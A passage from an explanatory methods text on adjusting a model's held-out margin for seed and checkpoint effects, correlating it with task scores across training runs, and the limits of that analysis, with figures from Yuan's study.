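Here $m_{st}$ is the held-out margin of seed $s$ at checkpoint $t$, $\bar m_s$ is that seed's average over all checkpoints, $\bar m_t$ is the average over all seeds at that checkpoint, and $\bar m$ is the overall average. If a run has a margin of 2.3 at step 400, its own average is 1.9, the average at step 400 is 2.0, and the overall average is 1.8, then the adjusted margin is 0.2. The run's margin at that step is slightly higher than we would expect from these averages.

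If the developer adjusts the task scores in the same way, a positive correlation means that a run tends to score better when its margin is unusually high for that point in training. The developer should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

Researchers can also test whether the margin helps them choose a checkpoint by comparing, for each seed, the selected task scores of the checkpoint with the largest margin and the last checkpoint. If the margin rises throughout training, these are the same checkpoint, and choosing by margin is no different from always training to the end.

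A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the margin is useless, because the runs' margins may be too similar to reveal a relationship. Yuan's eight runs, for example, all ended with margins between 6.1 and 7.7. Showing that any effect is negligible would take an equivalence test. Measuring the correlation is practical for small models with short answers. Yuan's study needed 40 saved checkpoints and 480 questions for each, or 19,200 answers in total.
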